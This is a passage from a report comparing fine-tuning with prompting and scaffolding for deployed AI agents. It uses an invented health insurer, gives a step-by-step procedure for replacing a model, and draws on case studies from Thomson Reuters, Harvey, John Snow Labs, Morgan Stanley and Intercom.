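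Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure using measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. By this measure, open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models in September 2026. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can do tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When a closed model reaches 12 hours, an open-weight one reaches about seven. Few of the insurer's cases would take a person seven hours.

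The gap in reliability can be much wider than these averages suggest. In the Microsoft test on business tasks, Kimi K3's average was nine points below Claude Opus 5's, but the number of tasks it passed on every attempt was less than a third of Opus 5's. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out. Training on the insurer's own cases might close some of the reliability gap, but the insurer would need repeated runs to measure that.

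### What changed when researchers replaced a model

A new model can score higher on average and still fail cases that the old one got right. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test in which the old and new models each tried to identify what the user wanted in the same 100 requests. (The paper uses "calibration" to mean adapting an agent to a new setting and checking that it qualifies there, not matching confidence to accuracy.)

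| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 3 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 18 |

The score rose from 75 to 79, with seven cases gained and three lost. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three, so the gain may be luck. The three lost cases could matter more than the overall score. If they were all newborns missing from their parents' plans, the insurer would have a new problem with one group of patients.

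Attempts to repair the new agent barely helped. A revised prompt that told the model to check its answer fixed two of the 21 errors but caused a new one. Retrying after a failure lowered the score to 78, and correcting the output by keywords changed no answers.

On a set of financial questions, replacing the base model made results slightly worse. Over 300 attempts, the new model failed 17 that the old one had got right and got 12 right that the old one had failed. One repair then fixed eight failures, including only five of those 17, and caused ten others.

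Another test shows that a failure after a swap may not be caused by the model. An agent attempted online shopping tasks 171 times, but a usage quota interrupted 132 of the attempts. The agent succeeded in 16% of all attempts and 69% of those the quota didn't interrupt. An insurer moving to a new provider needs to check that its account allows 24,000 calls a day.

These results come from existing records, not a controlled experiment. Liu and colleagues couldn't confirm the identities of the models, and they haven't yet tested their full procedure for adapting an agent. The numbers show what kinds of change to look for but don't measure how common they are.

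Some of the changes in task results would happen even without a new model. Liu and colleagues cite a study of seven models in three coding scaffolds, in which typically 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail when rerun with nothing changed. The rate was the same when the researchers swapped the scaffold. An insurer that runs each model once can't tell which failures the model change caused.

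### Replacing a model step by step

A careful replacement compares the two agents on the same cases, and keeps the old one ready until the new one has proved itself. The insurer could do it this way:

1. **Save the working agent.** Record the exact model version, settings, instructions, tools and checks, and store them with the test cases outside the provider's systems. OpenAI scheduled its services for storing prompts and running tests to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move those as well.
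2. **Fix the cases and the pass marks before trying the new model.** The insurer might choose 300 requests that its reviewers have already decided, including rare cancers, contradictory records and cases that the agent must hand to a clinician. Liu and colleagues suggest sorting each requirement into those to preserve, transform, add or retire. Better letters must not make up for a denial without a signature.
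3. **Run both models several times in the unchanged scaffold.** Five runs of each case on each model come to 3,000 runs, or 36,000 model calls, about a day and a half of normal use. The old agent's variation between runs shows how much of the difference is noise.
4. **Compare case by case, then repair.** The cases to study are those that the old agent always got right and the new one sometimes gets wrong. If the old agent was fine-tuned, the insurer should test the new model without training first, because it may already be good enough.
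5. **Reject repairs that break other cases.** Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on 236 test tasks in which agents averaged 65.8% with their original scaffolds. They averaged 66.5% when a gate weighed each edit's gains against its losses, but only 56.1% when the winning edit always went in.
6. **Test the finished agent once on new cases.** A second round of repairs needs another set.
7. **Run old and new together on live requests.** Both agents process each request, but only the old one can file a decision. Reviewers study the cases on which they disagree.
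8. **Switch one kind of request at a time, and go back if results fall below the pass mark.** Some customers of Tetrate, which sells software that picks a model for each request, work in a similar way. According to Marshall, they start with one team and extend the change only if answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

The insurer should decide how large a fall in accuracy it could accept, then test enough cases to rule out anything larger. Finding no significant drop isn't enough, because a small test would miss most drops. If the two agents are equally accurate and in one case in ten only one of them decides correctly, it takes about 6,000 cases to have a good chance of ruling out a fall of one percentage point. The insurer has only 300 prepared cases, but it receives about 6,000 live requests in three days.

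At that rate, reviewers would have about 200 disagreements a day to read, which would take 17 hours at five minutes each. They should also read a sample of the cases where the agents agree, since both models were wrong on 18 of the 100 requests in the intent test. The old agent's decision is useful for comparison, but it isn't always correct.

To go back to the old model, the insurer must also restore its old instructions and checks, because edits made for the new model may make the old one perform worse. The old model must also still be available. With six months' notice of its retirement, the insurer should start switching when the notice arrives, so that the old model remains available for a few months after the switch. Some teams keep an old model running for much longer. With an open-weight base, the insurer can store the old weights and adapter and reload them whenever it needs to.

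## What deployed agents use, sector by sector

Many teams with agents in use don't fine-tune their models, partly because they would have to train again for every new base model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed agent developers between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, they analysed the 86 that described a system in use or in a pilot. Their study shows what companies chose but doesn't measure how often each kind of agent did its job correctly.

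### What the 20 teams had built

| Choice | Teams, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A general model with no further training | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, always or for some clients | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 |
| A closed model, which customers can't download | 17 |
| A structured workflow, with the main steps set in advance | 16 |

Pan and colleagues summarise the first row as 70% of production agents, but that figure comes from the 20 interviewed teams, not the 86 surveyed systems. If the teams were a random sample, the true share could be from about 48% to 85%.

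Teams avoided fine-tuning because it took a lot of work to set up and had to be repeated with each model upgrade. Two teams said that a general model already met their needs. Teams usually picked the strongest model they could get, because it cost little compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers it helped. Of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning, three did so only for clients with enough data to justify the cost, and four also used models without fine-tuning.

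The main exception was agents that had to answer within a fixed time. Three of the four teams with such agents had trained their models. The fourth, which runs a voice agent, used a rented model and stored results for reuse. Four teams are too few to establish a pattern, but a small trained model answers faster than a large general one.

Most agents in the survey did little without supervision. Based on 60 answers, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Short runs give errors less chance to compound, whatever the model. Other teams gave their agents read-only access or let only their own staff use them. Most prompts were also simple. People wrote 79% of them by hand or with a model's help, and only 9% of respondents used a prompt optimiser.

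One interviewed team works on the doctors' side of the invented insurer's business, with an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests and get insurers' approval. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. A second model scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest, in case the scores are misleading. The team may learn of a mistake only when an approval is delayed or money is lost, so it has no quick score to train a model on. Its contract also forbids the model provider from training on the patients' records.

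Pan and colleagues' sample is limited because they began with teams in their own professional network, most of them in the Americas, and some companies don't let staff give interviews. They looked only at agents that had reached users, so the study can't show whether prompting or training fails more often before that point. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and several well-known software companies have released trained models since.

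### Software

An agent that writes code can compile it and run tests, which often show within minutes whether the code works. Few other fields offer such quick feedback. This helps both scaffolding and fine-tuning, because a general model can read the error and try again, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt.

General models are also better prepared for software than for most other work, because their makers put so much effort into it. In *Thomson*, a technical report from Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) ran many models in one scaffold on two sets of programming tasks. With no further training by the users, Kimi K3 averaged 66.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 57.4%. An organisation that runs such a model in Claude Code or Codex is therefore using a model its maker has already specialised for the job. But the maker can't have trained it on the organisation's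 private code, the kind of code on which C3 AI's trained model did best.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool, trains its own model, Composer. Lorica reports that Cursor tested several open-weight models on coding knowledge and on its own code, and chose Kimi K2.5. It then trained that model in coding environments with tools similar to those in its product, and built much of the training system itself.

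Fine-tuning suits a company that controls the scaffold. The fine-tuned models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested lost much of their advantage in unfamiliar scaffolds, but Composer works in the kind of scaffold it was trained for. An insurer whose programmers only use a coding tool doesn't control the scaffold, because the tool's maker can change it at any time.

Cursor offers Composer alongside other companies' models. This shows that a trained model can be good enough to sell, but it isn't evidence that Composer finishes tasks more reliably than Claude or GPT would in the same tool. Testing that would take repeated runs of each model on the same tasks in Cursor's scaffold.

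### Law

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sells CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. Lorica reports that the company's early LoRA training made its models better at the targeted tasks but worse at others. The company built its current model, Thomson, by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model. To limit forgetting, it mixed general material into the training data and checked a broad set of abilities at each stage.

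*How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) reports that the team paid particular attention to instruction-following because earlier research had found that domain training damages it most. A lawyer's request often specifies a format, a jurisdiction and a client's preferences, so a model that knows the law but ignores these creates more work. Thomson scored 91.4% on instruction-following, compared with 85.6% for the original Qwen model. Its score on command-line tasks fell from 54.0% to 48.3%, a drop of about five tasks out of 89.

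It is harder to say whether the training made legal research more reliable. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same research scaffold and tools, then scored their reports on factuality, the share of claims that the cited source supports, and completeness, the share of required points that the report covers.

| Model | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0.85 | 0.82 |
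| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Training made the reports more complete but barely changed their factuality. Access to good sources explains much of the factuality lead that Kardos-Nyheim presents as Thomson's main strength, and perhaps all of it against the strongest rivals. Thomson scored 0.83, compared to 0.65 and 0.68 for two leading general models, but it searched Westlaw and another legal database while they had only the open web. With the same tools, Opus 4.8 and the untrained Qwen model did slightly better than Thomson.

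A change to the scaffold could also provide most of the gain from training on some tests. Chen and colleagues had a model write three answers and then combine them into one in a fourth call. Averaged over four groups of tests, this raised the untrained Qwen model's score by 6.1 points to 71.2%. The trained model, Thomson, scored 71.9% with a single answer, and gained two more points when it also combined answers. Combining answers costs about four times as much per request.

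The company also ran a blind comparison in which 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 questions and chose between two answers to each. The editors were probably its own staff, since Thomson Reuters employs many people with that title. On legal questions, they compared Thomson, using its legal tools, with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic that again had only web search. They preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26% to 33%. They rated the answers about equal in legal soundness and Thomson's as more complete. They also preferred Thomson with its legal tools to the same weights without them, by 57% to 24%, which is about as wide a gap as its lead over the rivals.

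The company had other motives besides reliability. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, cited cost and compared using outside models to renting a house, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Kardos-Nyheim adds that customers worried about depending on another company's prices and plans. When Thomson came out in August 2026, CoCounsel still relied mostly on Claude.

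Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, dropped an early custom legal model after general models began to beat it on Harvey's own benchmark, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Harvey then built preset workflows around general models. In August 2026 it announced another model of its own, Tenet, after years of sending customers' work to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

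Tenet is Kimi K3 with a LoRA adapter, which Harvey trained by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal jobs. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* gives results on LAB, Harvey's own benchmark, in which a job has about 50 criteria on average and the agent passes only if it meets them all. An agent that met each criterion independently 98% of the time would pass only 36% of jobs. Training raised the share of new jobs that the model passed by nine percentage points, almost doubling it, but Tenet still fails about four in five.

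The test set-up may matter even more than the training. Those figures imply that Kimi K3 passed about 10% of jobs before training. The Kimi website reports that the same model scored 26.7% when tested by the company Artificial Analysis, which uses a different scaffold and judge. Harvey also found that the scaffold affected scores on another company's test of corporate legal work. Without any training, Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in the test's standard scaffold and 67.5% in Harvey's own, which lets the model work directly with the files. Harvey's scaffold also raised Claude Fable 5's score but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's.

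Harvey separated the effects of scaffold and training most clearly in due diligence, where lawyers search a company's documents for risks before a client buys it. A single task can involve 80 million tokens. The best of the ordinary set-ups met 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey then built a scaffold in which one agent searches the documents with code and delegates parts of the work to helper agents, each with its own context. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria in this scaffold. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on its own most thorough runs there raised the score to 60.1%, mostly by correcting its tendency to delegate too little. In the Salesforce study, the same combination of a finished scaffold and training on the model's own runs avoided harm.

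These are Harvey's figures on its own benchmark, and it describes Tenet as a research preview not yet in production. An independent test found a smaller difference between specialist and general products. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal products with ChatGPT on about 200 questions from American law firms. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them.

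The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The legal products scored six points higher on citation quality, which Vals AI attributes to their databases. They did worse on questions covering several jurisdictions than on the others, while ChatGPT did equally well on both. The larger legal vendors chose not to take part, and the legal products and ChatGPT all have newer models now. The test compares whole products, so its results can't be used to tell how much any vendor's model training contributed.

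### Medicine

The best-known early argument for prompting came from medicine. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, a method developed at Microsoft. For each exam question, a program found similar questions, showed them to GPT-4 with worked answers, asked the new question several times with the options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with further medical training, had scored 86.5%.

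Both models are long out of date, and later work shows that exam scores are a poor guide to diagnosis. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model that their company, John Snow Labs, had trained on medicine. It scored 89.4% on MedQA, close to Medprompt's result, but got only 24.0% right when it had to read 915 long case descriptions and name the diagnosis itself. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family got 22.2%.

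The researchers then put the smaller model in a fixed workflow:

1. The model copies the patient's facts into set fields, such as symptoms present, symptoms absent, test results and timeline. Later steps may use only these facts about the patient.
2. A program searches medical literature and a library of diagnostic hints, and a short note sums up what it found, without naming diseases.
3. The model proposes about four possible diagnoses with a score and a short reason for each.
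4. It lists evidence for and against each one, starting every point with an exact quotation from the patient's facts. Code deletes any point whose quotation doesn't match.
5. It chooses one of the proposed diagnoses, or reports that the evidence is insufficient.

The workflow raised the score to 60.1%. The weights were the same before and after, so the 36-point gain did not come from the medical training. The gain includes the benefit of the literature search, which may be inflated. The benchmark's cases come from published journal reports, so a search of 200 million papers might find the article that a case came from. The note leaves out disease names, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

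Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 50% and 51% and cost more per case. This is weaker evidence for the specialist because the general models appear to have answered without the workflow. Bayeshi and colleagues also report that the workflow corrected some cases that larger general models had got wrong. A hospital might therefore do even better with a strong general model in the same workflow, though it might not be allowed to send patients' records to the model's owner.

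The insurer could copy the quotation check without training anything. If the agent must support every reason for a denial with an exact quotation from the patient's records, a program can reject invented quotations before a clinician reads the case. The clinician would still have to judge whether each quotation supports the reason.

### Finance

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* found that GPT-4 did better than Bloomberg's model on several of the same public tests, such as questions about company reports. A stronger general model can quickly overtake a specialist, as also happened to Harvey's first model. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from financial training, since GPT-4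 came from a much larger training effort.

Recent results in tax, a neighbouring field, are closer. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Thomson averaged 85.1%, compared with 81.9% for the Qwen model it came from. Two general models that Thomson Reuters had not trained scored higher, with Claude Opus 4.8 averaging 86.3% and Kimi K3 86.7%. Training added about three points to the Qwen model's average, and switching to the newer Kimi K3 would have added nearly five.

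The scaffold made a larger difference on a harder tax test that Vals AI ran independently. Thomson scored 44.0% with a single answer and 52.8% when it wrote three answers and combined them. On a finance test, the same change raised its score from 39.0% to 42.1%.

Banks have been more willing to train models for their old computer code than for financial judgement. Morgan Stanley fine-tuned DevGen.AI on its own code, some of it decades old, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026). The tool translates languages such as Cobol into plain English descriptions, which developers use to write new code. The bank estimates that the tool has reviewed more than nine million lines and saved its 15,000 developers 280,000 hours, or about 19 hours each. PYMNTS gives no comparison with a general model that could search the same code.

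Oumi, a company that sells model training, offers such a comparison in its own case study. The company says that a general AI system failed about half of its code-translation tests at a large American bank, which then used Oumi's platform to help modernise 100 million lines. Oumi also argues that a general model can cost five to ten times as much to run as a specialised one, that a bank using the same model as its competitors gains no advantage, and that every request sends business data to an outside company.

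These reasons can justify fine-tuning a model even if it doesn't reduce mistakes, but the bank should then check that it doesn't increase them. For calculations and record-keeping, Srivastava's construction-finance test suggests that a company could automate some tasks first. A model without fine-tuning was dependable on payroll but not on billing, so the company could automate payroll and improve the tools for the other tasks before paying for training.

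### Customer service

Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, answers questions for thousands of companies. Intercom has replaced its models several times, and in 2024 it switched the main answering model from OpenAI's GPT to Anthropic's Claude. Fortune (2024) reported Intercom's own figure that the new version resolved 51% of conversations. Intercom later moved one smaller task off GPT, and that change shows more clearly when training is worthwhile.

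Before Intercom's agent Fin searches for an answer, a model rewrites the customer's question in a short standard form. GPT-4.1 used to do this, and Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said in an interview that the bill might have been $250,000 a month, though he didn't remember exactly (Bronsdon, 2026, *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*). Intercom trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace it and saved almost all of that. If he is right about the amount, the saving would repay the invented insurer's $120,000 training cost in about two weeks. The task is narrow, it runs on almost every conversation, and Intercom has records of which conversations ended well. Few of the insurer's calls meet all three conditions.

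Reid also said that Fin's resolution rate rose from 30% at launch to nearly 70%, and that most of the gain came from the systems around the main model. This supports investing in the scaffold, but some of those systems were trained models. Intercom fine-tuned one model to find relevant help articles and built another to rank them, using records of which answers had resolved a problem. A company can therefore use a vendor's model as its main model and still train the small components that supply its input.

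Reid was much less keen on specialising through prompts alone. If Intercom wrote a separate prompt for each business that uses Fin, a change to one part of a prompt could affect behaviour elsewhere, and the company would have thousands of versions to test. Intercom prefers to improve one system for everyone.

In 2026 Intercom went further and replaced the main answering model, by then Claude Sonnet 4.0, with its own model, Apex 1.0. VentureBeat reports that Intercom started from an open-weight model and trained it by reinforcement learning, using scores from real customer conversations. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%.

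Apex's average advantage over newer general models was smaller. Intercom's figures, given in Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*, put Apex at 73.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 (71.1% each) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (69.6%). Intercom says Fin resolves almost two million problems a week, so a two-point lead would mean around 55,000 more resolved conversations a week. For a company with far fewer customers, the gain might not cover the cost of a 60-person AI group like Intercom's.

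Intercom says it changed to Apex for speed and much lower cost as well as accuracy. Its chief executive also argues that a company using the same general model as its rivals has no lasting way to stand out, though he had earlier expected the advantage to come from everything built around other companies' models. According to the Fin website, Apex 2.0 has since produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than the first version.

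A conversation can count as resolved when the customer has given up or left happy with wrong information. Intercom therefore also counts "hard" resolutions, in which the customer confirms that the answer solved the problem, and checks that their ratio to other resolutions stays about the same when it changes models. Reid found that slower replies sometimes raised the resolution rate, perhaps because customers thought the agent had done more work, so speed can also distort the comparison between models. A patient who receives a wrong denial may also stop writing, so the insurer would need reviewers to check whether the decisions are correct.
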